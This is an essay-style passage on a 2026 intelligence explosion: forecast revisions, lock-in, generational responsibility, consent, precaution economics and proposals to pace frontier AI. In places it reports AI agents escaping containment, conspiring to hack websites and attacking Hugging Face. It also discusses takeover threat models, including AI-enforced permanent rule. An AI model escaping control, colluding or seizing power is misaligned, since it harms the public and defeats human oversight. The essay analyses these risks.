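The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks that sceptics have also moved their standards. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed to panic once AI agents broke out of containment and conspired to hack websites, or once AI solved one of the famous Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Both happened in 2026, and he complains that people now name some other feat that would change their minds. His account fits Yudkowsky's prediction that no achievement would count. But Aaronson wrote down these conditions after the events had happened, and they match the summer's news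 suspiciously well, so they are much weaker evidence than a list written in 2006 would be.

### The revisions of November 2026

METR's report on Anthropic surprised many of the subject's closest followers. Mowshowitz notes that even METR's team had not expected AI to be speeding up research so much. Within two weeks, several forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier. On 19 November, Croxton (2026) wrote in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, on the military news site Defense One, that according to experts, superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year.

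| Forecaster | Earlier view | View in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029 | All the authors think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down |
| Patel | Superintelligence at least most of a decade away | By 2030, and possibly in 2027 |

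The AI Futures Project made the most precise forecast, and it was wrong. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they had barely changed their dates and felt "somewhat more confident" in them. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given this less than a 4% chance. The world had been well behind the AI 2027 scenario in February, but by this measure it was five months ahead in November.

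When a result is this unlikely under a model, something unlikely may have happened, or the measurement or the model may be wrong. If METR's finding was ten times as probable with a true speed-up of 1.7 or more as with a smaller one, someone who had put the chance of a speed-up that large at 4% should raise it to about 29%. Going past 50% would take a finding more than 24 times as probable, which is hard to claim given METR's wide range of uncertainty. The authors' large revision is therefore reasonable only if they had also lost some trust in their old model. They had good reason to, since forecasts had mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress, and they spent part of the update looking for what was wrong with the model.

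Their new dates depend heavily on how they use the finding. When they kept only the runs of their model in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026, the median date for AI that could replace the best researchers was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

Patel had been a skeptic, arguing for a year and a half that AI lacked basic abilities to learn. Besides METR's report, he cited Anthropic's figure that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research work in August, up from less than 1% in February. He also argued that AI's way of doing mathematics, persistently solving well-defined problems without inventing new theories, should be even more useful in AI research, because companies care more about whether a method works than why.

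But these revisions are not independent, so treating them as separate confirmations would count some of the same evidence twice. The AI Futures Project and Patel both relied on METR's report, and Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, helped Patel research and write his essay.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thought the forecasters were moving in the right direction but should have done so months earlier, and he worried that some were overreacting. He put the chance of AI taking over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. Forecasters had some reason not to rely on a company's own estimate, but because they waited for outside confirmation, they learned of the acceleration late. It will be clear by the end of 2027 whether the AI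 Futures Project's new date was too early, though historians may argue for much longer about whether 2026 was a turning point.

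## What the generation that triggers it would be responsible for

Every generation leaves its successors things they did not choose, such as debts, borders and a warmer climate, but the successors can usually undo some of the damage. People who set off an intelligence explosion might leave behind something that nobody could undo. If so, they would have a heavier responsibility than earlier generations did, though it isn't obvious who those people would be.

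Writers call such a result lock-in. MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, takes his definition from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world becomes locked in when there was real uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. A locked-in feature can still change. Suppose the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the world from then on. Once a country won that race, there would be much less uncertainty about the long-run future, even if the winner kept rewriting its laws for centuries.

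### How people could settle the future

Extinction is the obvious example, but MacAskill thinks it might determine less about the distant future than people assume. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years that Earth stays habitable. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe at about a half. Those estimates leave roughly a one in four chance that the region would stay empty. If the other civilisations would be as good as ours, preventing human extinction does only about a quarter as much for the very distant future as it would if no one could replace us. Preventing it would still matter enormously to everyone alive at the time.

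A small group could also take permanent control. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who might refuse an order or change sides. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how AI could do these jobs with complete loyalty to one person. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arrive before that of AI seizing power for itself, because a takeover is easier for AI systems that are helping people who already have some power.

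An intelligence explosion would also make a country's small lead over a rival more valuable, just as it would widen the gap between a company's internal and public models. If AI systems doubled in power every month, a country six months ahead would have systems 64 times as powerful as its rival's.

The winners could end up ruling forever without a plan for doing so. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can at first guarantee their power for only ten years. They use that time to secure another twenty years, and then use those twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". People could therefore pass the point of no return before anyone had invented the technology that makes the lock-in permanent.

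Finally, people could build their values into AI. Finnveden and his co-authors describe how a dominant power might preserve a constitution indefinitely, and MacAskill summarises the method roughly as follows:

1. Train an AI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give that AI enough power to enforce it, for example by building robot soldiers and police that obey the constitution and consult the AI in any dispute.
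3. Store copies of the AI in many places, so that nobody can destroy them all.
4. As the AI systems that enforce the constitution learn and change, load the original and use it to check that they still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution.

Values could also become fixed without a dictator. If people can choose the values of their children or their AI systems, many will choose their own. MacAskill worries that this could end moral progress, which may depend on new generations growing up with different views from older ones. He expects more of the future to be settled this century in ways like these than by extinction or an AI takeover.

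### Whether anything lasts that long

Thorstad, in *The scope of longtermism*, doubts that people's actions often have large effects on the distant future. He cites economists' research on the effects of historical events over decades or centuries. American bombers devastated parts of Japan and Vietnam, but half a century later economists found no significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the areas hit hardest and those hit least. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. A few effects seem to have lasted, such as lower trust in the parts of Africa that suffered most from the slave trade, but researchers dispute many of these findings.

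Thorstad adds that even when an effect lasts, people can rarely tell beforehand whether it will be good. Rome's destruction of Carthage changed the course of Western civilisation, and it is still very hard to say whether that was for the better.

This is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to be steering the next million years. It is weaker evidence against lock-in by AI, because people who wanted to rebuild Hiroshima helped it recover, and lock-in would leave nobody able to rebuild what had been lost. Extinction or a permanent tyranny is also easier to judge beforehand than the fall of Carthage was. Thorstad accepts that the effect on the distant future may have been the best reason for the US programme that mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide.

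Hanson disputes the mechanism in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He points out that living forever does not keep anyone's values stable. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, but their values often change. Software does not age either, yet it stops working properly as everything around it changes.

Checking an AI against its original would catch some of this drift, but the original would still have to interpret situations that its makers never imagined. If they had banned slavery without considering minds that can be copied, the original would have to decide whether copying a mind and putting the copies to work was slavery, and the two possible answers could lead to very different societies.

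In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his own argument and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". So it seems unjustified to be confident that AI could lock anything in for billions of years.

But people can be responsible for much shorter effects. If a dictatorship with a robot army collapsed after 300 years, Thorstad would be right that it had not lasted, but about ten generations would have lived under it. The generation that triggered the intelligence explosion would owe those people an explanation, whether or not the galaxy recovered.

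### Who the responsible generation would be

In *Technology and Responsibility*, the philosopher Hans Jonas (1972) argued that modern technology had made older ethics inadequate. Rules such as loving your neighbour, he observed, are about people who are alive at the same time and deal with each other directly. Nobody used to blame a well-meaning person for the remote effects of a careful act. Jonas thought that once people could permanently damage the whole planet, they needed a new rule, which was to act only in ways "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life".

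He addressed this rule to governments, because what matters is the combined effect of everyone's actions. But he saw that governments answer to people alive now. "The non-existent has no lobby", he wrote, and by the time future people can complain, the culprits will be dead.

The philosopher Henry Shue made a similar argument about climate change in his book *The Pivotal Generation*, which he explained in the Current Affairs interview *The World Needs Many New Climate Activists Right Now* (2023). Earlier generations changed the climate without meaning to. People alive now are the first to understand what is happening, and perhaps the last who can prevent some of it, because once the ocean is warm enough to melt the edges of Greenland's ice sheets, nobody will be able to stop the glaciers from sliding into the sea. Many people first ask why they should have to deal with it, and Shue answers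 that otherwise things will get a lot worse. He agreed with his interviewer that the duty to fight Hitler fell on whoever happened to be alive between 1939 and 1945, although they had done nothing to deserve it.

Being responsible here means having a job to do rather than being at fault, so a generation could be responsible for handling an intelligence explosion well even if most of its members had never wanted one.

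The comparison with climate change is only partly apt. Billions of people warm the climate by heating their homes and driving to work, so it makes some sense to say that a generation is doing it, but a single company with a few thousand employees might set off an intelligence explosion. Climate change also gets worse if everyone carries on as usual, whereas an intelligence explosion happens only if somebody builds the systems that cause it. Unlike the soldiers who fought Hitler, an AI company that built them would have created the emergency it then had to manage.

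Companies can reply that their rivals would do it anyway, so the emergency is as unavoidable for any one of them as the war was. This argument has some merit, but every company can make it about the others, and each company's progress adds to the others' excuse. A company that relies on this argument ought at least to support an agreement that would stop them all.

Shue thinks that people in the same generation can have different duties, and that whoever made most of a mess should do most to clean it up. If the United States and India both cut their emissions by 3% a year, it would be unfair to India, which had emitted much less and where roughly 300 million people had no electricity. He also doesn't expect someone with two jobs to spend her evenings on energy policy. But he says that "what you are able to do is partly up to you", since most people with some free time could learn more or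 join a group.

By these standards, the heads of a few AI companies and the governments that could regulate them have most of the responsibility for an intelligence explosion. AI researchers come next. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests researchers form a "union of concerned computer scientists" and refuse to work for any company or government that crosses certain lines. They would need to do it soon, because a threat to stop work is useless once AI can do their work. Investors, journalists, customers and voters have some influence, but much less.

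Talking about a generation's responsibility is useful when it reminds these outsiders that they can do something, but a chief executive who talks this way misleadingly spreads the responsibility for a few people's decisions over eight billion others.

### Duties that conflict

Jonas's rule implies a duty to avoid catastrophe. He thought people's power to act had outgrown their ability to foresee the results, and that they should hold back when they cannot foresee the results.

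Ord's book *The Precipice* adds a duty to leave choices open. Ord thinks that once humanity is safe from catastrophe, it should go through a "long reflection" on what kind of future would be best before it does anything irreversible. MacAskill agrees and says, in passages that Hanson quotes, that it would be worth spending many centuries on this before people lock in any values or spread to other stars.

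Someone would have to keep the world stable for all that time and prevent the most aggressive societies from taking over. Hanson objects that any power strong enough to do this could itself cause the lock-in that MacAskill fears. MacAskill recognises part of the problem, which he calls the "lock-in paradox", where people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in later. But Hanson complains that MacAskill never considers how dangerous those institutions could be.

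This objection seems serious for a world authority that supervises centuries of debate, but weaker for more limited rules. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests an international agreement not to send settlers' probes beyond the Solar System, at least for a while or until there is wide approval. That would prohibit one irreversible act and leave people free to argue about everything else.

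Some choices also stay open only if people act early. The United States and China could agree now that whichever of them builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of an enormous fortune to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one of them has built it, that country has no reason to sign, so a generation that put off the question to keep its options open could lose this one.

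In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that every second of delay in settling the universe loses a huge number of possible lives, but he concluded that safety matters far more than speed. If the future could last a billion years, raising the chance of having it by one percentage point is worth as much as ten million years of it, so a delay that long would be worth accepting for that gain.

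Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gets a very different answer by counting only people who already exist. About 170,000 of them die every day. He compares superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. Suppose that people now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would mean living about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

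(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Bostrom also considers waiting while researchers make it safer. In his model, the best delay is usually no more than a few years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. An early launch is favoured if safety research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. He suggests it would often be best to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully, though he warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

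The case for short delays is stronger than this may suggest, even if only existing people count. In Bostrom's timing model, everyone faces the same constant risk of death until superintelligence arrives, and a life expectancy of 40 years implies a risk of 2.5% a year. But only about 0.75% of the people alive actually die each year (170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year). A year's delay would therefore save more existing people than it lost if it reduced the risk of superintelligence killing everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points, even if superintelligence could have prevented all 62 million deaths from its first day. If safety research works at all, it could probably achieve that reduction while the risk was still high.

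Bostrom does not claim that only existing people matter. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says that other important factors would affect which timing was best overall. In the discussion of the paper, a reader objected that even people alive now want more than long lives, since they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. The reply was that concern for children favours waiting longer, while concern for elderly parents favours hurrying.

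The duty to avoid catastrophe and the duty to help people now alive clearly conflict. A long reflection need not conflict with helping them, because people could use AI to cure diseases while they put off settling the galaxy. The reflection might conflict with avoiding catastrophe, since a government that could detect every secret weapons laboratory could also detect every dissident. If people had to choose, they could begin by asking which mistake they could correct later. Many people would die during a few years' delay, and nobody could bring them back, but the survivors could still change course, which would be impossible after extinction or a permanent tyranny.

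### Consent

If a company launched superintelligence, a few people would be deciding for everyone whether to take the risk, whereas a patient decides for herself whether to have a dangerous operation. The mathematician Olle Häggström, then 58, complained in *Full speed ahead* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had more influence than almost anyone else on whether Häggström would live to 65. He found the case for rushing "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

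The people taking the risk would disagree about when to take it. Suppose a one-year delay would raise the chance that superintelligence goes well from 80% to 82%. A healthy 20-year-old has less than a 0.1% chance of dying during that year, so waiting would raise her chance of living to see a good outcome from 80% to almost 82%. For a man with a 10% chance of dying that year, waiting would lower it from 80% to about 74%. If both care only about their own survival, she would prefer to wait and he would not.

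He could fairly say that nobody asked his permission for the delay either. Both choices leave some people worse off without their agreement, so unanimous consent is impossible. But the choices are not equivalent. Most people think that exposing someone to a new danger requires much more justification than failing to give them a cure that doesn't exist yet. A hospital needs a patient's permission to try a drug on her, but not to take a long time developing it.

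Governments often impose risks on people who object, and their decisions can be legitimate if the people affected had a fair say in them. On this view, an elected government's decision to risk an intelligence explosion would be more legitimate than a company board's. But Americans are about 4% of the world's population, and an intelligence explosion that began in California could kill people in Kenya who had no say in the US government's decision.

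Voters and governments already care little about foreigners or people who might live in future millennia, as one reply in an exchange about *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out, but that hardly gives them the right to gamble with other people's lives. An international agreement would have a stronger claim to legitimacy. In January 2026, Forethought published papers on several possibilities, including an international project to develop AGI and a global convention on the intelligence explosion.

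Nobody can ask future people for their consent. The closest substitute may be to leave them able to reverse what they dislike. This gives the present generation a reason to avoid making its choices permanent even when it is sure of its own values, because a decision needs less consent from later people if they can change it.

### Whether people could be blamed for not knowing

People can fail in all these duties and still not deserve blame, if they had no way of knowing what they were doing. Philosophers disagree about when ignorance is an excuse. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), Holly Smith imagined a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes by giving it too much oxygen. He doesn't know the danger because he hasn't read the recent issue of his medical journal that explained it. Smith separated the harmful act, which he commits in good faith, from the earlier failure that left him ignorant.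 If we blame him, it seems to be because of that earlier failure.

Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen later argued from cases like this that people deserve blame much less often than we think. If the doctor did not realise that he ought to read the journal, we have to ask whether he was to blame for that ignorance too, and so on, until we find a moment when he knowingly did something wrong. There may be no such moment, or no way to find it. Critics such as William FitzPatrick replied that someone can be to blame for ignorance that comes from laziness, arrogance or self-deception, if we could reasonably have expected better of them.

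The critics' view fits ordinary judgements better. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), W. K. Clifford described a shipowner who suspects that his old ship is unsafe. Repairs would be expensive, so he reminds himself how many voyages it has survived until he sincerely believes it will survive another. Clifford held him guilty of the passengers' deaths when it sank, and thought he would be just as guilty if it had arrived safely. Few people would trust him with another ship, even though Zimmerman and Rosen might excuse him if he never noticed that he was deceiving himself.

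Some ignorance about an intelligence explosion is unavoidable. Nobody in 1965 could have measured how strongly AI would speed up AI research, and even with perfect data nobody in 2026 could be certain that the explosion would determine the rest of history. Blaming anyone for not knowing these things would be as unfair as blaming the mill owners of 1800 for global warming.

Other ignorance exists because nobody has looked. Researchers have proposed experiments that would show more clearly whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration, and companies could run them now. Jonas thought that knowledge had become "a prime duty", and that people should know more when their actions have larger effects. A company that spends billions of dollars making AI more powerful, and very little on measuring how fast progress is accelerating, would be much like Smith's doctor. If it had read the proposals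 and still spent its money this way, it would be closer to the shipowner.

When one group withholds evidence from another, only the people who could not see it can plead ignorance. Current Affairs' interviewer noted that fossil fuel companies had lied to the public about the climate for years, which makes the public's slow response easier to forgive and the companies' harder. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report were not lies, and the company reasonably feared helping its rivals go faster. But anyone who keeps a secret to protect the public takes on the public's share of the duty to act on it. Readers of the report still have some responsibility, because they know that passages are missing and can demand that someone accountable to them read those passages.

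People can deserve blame for ignoring a turning point even if they were not certain they were living at one. We would not excuse a man for firing a gun into a crowd because he was only 20% sure it was loaded. Even Erdil, a sceptic, thought there might be a 20% chance of an explosion within three years. People who knew of such estimates would have been warned, even if they did not expect an explosion.

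They might also say there was no time to think. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which the last hundred years of technology arrive in ten, while people still think and talk at their usual speed. This would be like living through the real century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. On the faster timetable, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert believed that even a 24-hour deadline would have made their choice "quite different and filled with far more risks".

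It would be hard to blame a president for a bad decision made in 20 minutes. But if he and his predecessors had been told years earlier that he might have only 20 minutes, and none of them had prepared, they would be to blame for not preparing, as Smith's doctor was for not reading his medical journal.

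## How to act without knowing whether this is the moment

No one can know beforehand whether an intelligence explosion will come, and a government that prepares for one will have wasted money if it doesn't. But the government can often still decide whether to take a precaution by comparing what the precaution costs with the loss it might prevent.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

If a precaution costs C and has a probability p of averting a loss L, its expected benefit is p × L. It is worth taking when that is more than C, which means when

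p > C/L

The relevant probability is the chance that the precaution averts the loss. This is usually much smaller than the chance of an intelligence explosion, because money spent on the precaution does no good if the explosion never happens, if it turns out to be harmless, or if the precaution fails.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government could spend $2 billion on inspectors, emergency plans and the means to suspend AI research quickly. The disaster it fears would cost $10 trillion, so C/L is 1 in 5,000. Its officials make three estimates:

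- An intelligence explosion has a 10% chance of starting within five years.
- If one starts and the government is unprepared, it has a 10% chance of causing the disaster.
- The preparations have a 20% chance of preventing a disaster that would otherwise happen.

Multiplying these gives a probability of 0.2%, or 1 in 500, which is ten times the threshold. The expected benefit is $20 billion.

If the other two estimates are right, the preparations are worth their cost as long as the chance of an explosion is above 1%. Erdil and Kokotajlo could therefore both support them, although Kokotajlo expects an explosion much sooner, but someone who shares Thorstad's low prior might not. If the preparations had only a 1% chance of preventing the disaster, however, the chance of an explosion would have to be above 20% to justify them.

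The rule becomes unreliable when the possible loss is vast. Suppose the disaster would prevent a trillion trillion future lives, which is MacAskill's figure for a humanity that settles part of the galaxy. Suppose also that $2 billion spent on health care would save 400,000 people. The rule would then favour spending the money on the precaution even if it had only one chance in 2.5 million trillion of working. Nobody can estimate a probability that small, and almost any scheme, or its opposite, might meet the threshold.

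Philosophers call it "fanaticism" to let a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweigh a nearly certain ordinary one. Hayden Wilkinson has defended fanaticism, but a government can prepare for an intelligence explosion without agreeing with him. In the example, the chance is 1 in 500 and the loss is less than a tenth of what the world produces in a year, so the case for preparing doesn't depend on benefits on the scale of a galaxy.

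The rule also assumes that a precaution can't do harm. If the precaution has a probability q of causing an equally large loss, p − q has to exceed C/L. For example, a president might use the power to suspend AI research to take control of the companies' AI. If the chance of this causing an equally large disaster were more than 0.18%, the preparations would no longer be worth $2 billion.

### Why waiting for proof can fail

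People who are unsure about a danger often wait for better evidence, which is sensible if they will still have time to act when it arrives. If they need more time to respond than they have left by then, waiting has the same result as deciding to do nothing. In Chan and colleagues' example, AI progress becomes ten times as fast about 17 months after full automation. A legislature that needed 18 months to pass a law and hire inspectors would be too late even if it started on the day of full automation, and demanding more proof before starting would delay it further.

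In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the giant tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. Two hobbits have to persuade him to defend his forest while an army is already cutting it down.

Preparing in advance shortens the response, and it also makes expensive measures easier to justify. Suppose that actually suspending AI research would cost $100 billion in delayed benefits, on top of the $2 billion for preparations. Suspending it today would cost $102 billion for an expected benefit of at most $20 billion, which is a bad bargain. But the government could pass a law today that suspends research only when certain evidence appears. If that evidence would always appear in a real explosion, which has a 10% chance of happening, and there is also a 5% chance of a false alarm, the expected cost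 is

$2 billion + 0.15 × $100 billion = $17 billion

The law is now only just worth having, and it would not be if the chance of a false alarm rose above 8%. Governments could therefore respond to weak evidence with cheap measures, such as sending in more inspectors, and require much stronger evidence before suspending anything.

Somebody also has to decide whether the evidence has appeared. METR, Anthropic and Cotra could not agree whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold, and a government that waited for them to agree would lose much of the time it had gained by preparing. The law could name the body that decides, set a deadline, and require a company to prove it is still below the threshold whenever the measurements are ambiguous.

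### Spending now or saving for later

Instead of taking a precaution now or doing nothing, people can save the money and use it later. Harris's *Summary*, a guide to MacAskill's 2020 paper for the Global Priorities Institute, gives the example of a dollar that grows by 5% a year after inflation and becomes about $17,000 in 200 years (1.05^200). An altruist who doesn't mind when the good happens should therefore spend the dollar today only if it would do at least 17,000 times as much good as a dollar spent in 200 years.

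The economist Philip Trammell has made a similar case for what he calls patient philanthropy. Most donors and governments care more about the near future than about later centuries, so they tend to pay for the best projects available today. Someone who cares as much about later people as about those alive now can leave today's projects to those donors and governments, let a fund grow, and spend it in a later period that hardly anyone else is providing for.

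Harris notes that living at the hinge of history would be a powerful reason to spend now, because the best opportunities would soon be gone. In 2020 MacAskill thought it unlikely that we were living at the hinge, so the case for investing remained strong. But by 2025 he put the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at over one in three.

Suppose there is a one in three chance that an explosion within ten years leaves money unable to influence anything. A dollar invested for those ten years grows to $1.63, but with only a two in three chance of still being useful, its expected value is about $1.09, so nearly all the gain from waiting is lost. If the chance of an explosion were one in two, the expected value would be 81 cents, and the donor would do better to spend the dollar now unless better opportunities were likely to come along.

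The 200-year calculation is even more fragile. If there is a 2% chance each year that something makes the fund useless, such as war, confiscation or a permanent dictatorship, the expected value after 200 years falls from about $17,000 to about $300. That is still a large return, so the case for patience holds if the yearly risk is small, but not if there is a large risk in the next decade.

An explosion might instead make saving more attractive. If shares in AI companies rose a hundredfold during the first year, and money could still buy influence then, a donor who had already sold hers would regret it. Harris also mentions the argument that altruists have less influence when the economy is growing very fast, because rapid change disrupts long-term plans. But however rich a donor became, she couldn't buy five years of safety research in a month or train experienced inspectors overnight. So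 it seems best to pay early for work that takes a long time, and to keep savings for work that money can speed up.

### What governments could do

Chan and colleagues want governments to see what is happening inside AI companies, to be able to steer or restrain an intelligence explosion, and to help society adapt to one.

Governments could require AI companies to report how much of their research AI does and how they divide their spending between people, experiments and AI labour. Economists need those figures to estimate whether the feedback can sustain itself. Governments could also place auditors inside the companies permanently, as American regulators do at nuclear power plants. This should be the easiest proposal to accept, since sceptics would learn from the figures too.

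Steering is more expensive and more dangerous. Chan and colleagues suggest limits on how much AI capabilities can increase in a given period, ways to pause particular research work in a data centre, and isolated networks for testing automated researchers. Countries could also agree to share incident reports and to say beforehand whether they would try to stop a rival from rapidly expanding its automated research. These agreements depend on each country being able to check the others' compliance, so the tools for checking have to be built first.

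Adapting means making society less fragile. Chan and colleagues recommend emergency plans for mass unemployment or a loss of control over AI, better medical defences against engineered diseases, and rules that require the government's AI to obey the law. Many of these would be useful even if no explosion happened. They are urgent because AI may speed up some threats more than the defences against them. For instance, AI could help design both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus would spread by itself, while someone would have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to one person at a time.

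### The call to slow down

In the summer of 2026, an open letter called for preparations to "pace" frontier AI, or limit how fast the most advanced systems improve. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the Hugging Face attack alarmed many of the people who were still arguing about when pacing would be prudent. More than 1,000 AI workers also petitioned the US government, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

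On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive joined them in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6–12 months a group of AI agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet.

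He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

Amodei thought that slowing down AI development in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying them would have taught researchers little about how to control powerful AI. He believes today's models can teach researchers a great deal, and that using an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the danger. On this view, a delay is most useful shortly before AI becomes dangerous, so it is important to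 recognise when that is.

Altman, Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft agreed within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia dissented and Washington called the idea a hoax (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). At the end of September President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". By the end of November legislation had largely stalled, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thought this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January.

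### A speed limit

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further by outlining a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Besides risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators, the law would block companies from training or using models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety and security had also improved. Evidence would trigger this restriction. The law would also impose a "speed limit", a period during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.

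The speed limit is the more original idea, because it could restrain an explosion without anyone having to detect it. Ord pointed out that progress can't accelerate without limit if each generation of AI takes some minimum time, and a compulsory wait would create such a minimum. Suppose a generation takes 90 days today and always brings the same improvement. With a 14-day wait in every generation, progress could never be more than about 6.4 times as fast as it is now (90 ÷ 14). With a 60-day wait the limit would be 1.5 times, and with a 90-day wait progress could not speed up at all.

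Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the law, but Anthropic has adopted 14 for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) took the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and rivals. At today's pace, 14 days would lengthen a 90-day generation by about 16%, and probably delay progress by less, because researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait. A company could also get round the rule by making many small improvements, each not "significantly more capable" than the last, or by making each generation a bigger jump. To prevent this, the law would need a measure of capability, so it would not completely avoid the problem of measurement.

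Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It said the delay had helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its systems. Parekh adds that the company was moving over 100 more technical staff to safety and security work.

### Objections to slowing down

A slowdown delays AI's benefits as well as its dangers. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5–10 years. Some of the people who die during a delay might otherwise have lived. This is a strong objection to a long delay that achieves little. It is a weaker objection to a short delay that researchers use well, especially if they can still use the new model for safety work in the meantime, as they can under the 14-day rule.

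Rivals may not slow down. In January Amodei himself had called the idea of substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", since authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". A reader quoted in *Dario Amodei The Adolescence of Technology* answered that predicting whether countries could cooperate seems about as hard as predicting whether AI will be misaligned, so confidence about either is premature. In the comments on *AI pause will likely backfire*, one reader objected that critics merely assume arms control is impossible. Another asked how likely arms control was when the leaders of the United States, China, Russia and Israel all describe AI as a technology they must have.

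Amodei still considers a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", but thinks democracies have room to slow down somewhat. He says American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of China. A six-week delay would therefore use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead if China kept going at full speed, and repeated delays would soon use up the rest. He wants tighter controls on exports to China to preserve the lead. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is also fairly pessimistic about international restraint, but argues that political will could change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world. If it does, an agreement will be much more useful if diplomats have already drafted it.

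Emergency powers are easy to abuse. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed rules to slow every company except one it favours. The government could then control the most powerful AI in the country while claiming to protect the public. A law could reduce this danger by making the powers expire after a few months and letting courts review each order, although courts may be too slow. Reporting requirements carry much less of this risk, which is another reason to begin with them.

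The rules might also benefit the companies that propose them. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) complains that Amodei has again asked the government to impose his proposed regulations on all frontier AI companies, and notes that the idea was poorly received outside Anthropic. A company that is ahead has an obvious interest in slowing everyone down. But his proposals would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would not burden small firms directly. If the wait applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own does, it would mostly affect the leader, and the companies behind could catch up. A limit on everyone's rate of progress would be more suspicious, because it would preserve the companies' current ranking.

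Some critics think Amodei asks for too little. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports much of the proposed law but calls even Anthropic's safeguards "woefully inadequate". Amodei hopes that Anthropic will lead a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. He admits that this works best when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that a company can set a good example from second place.
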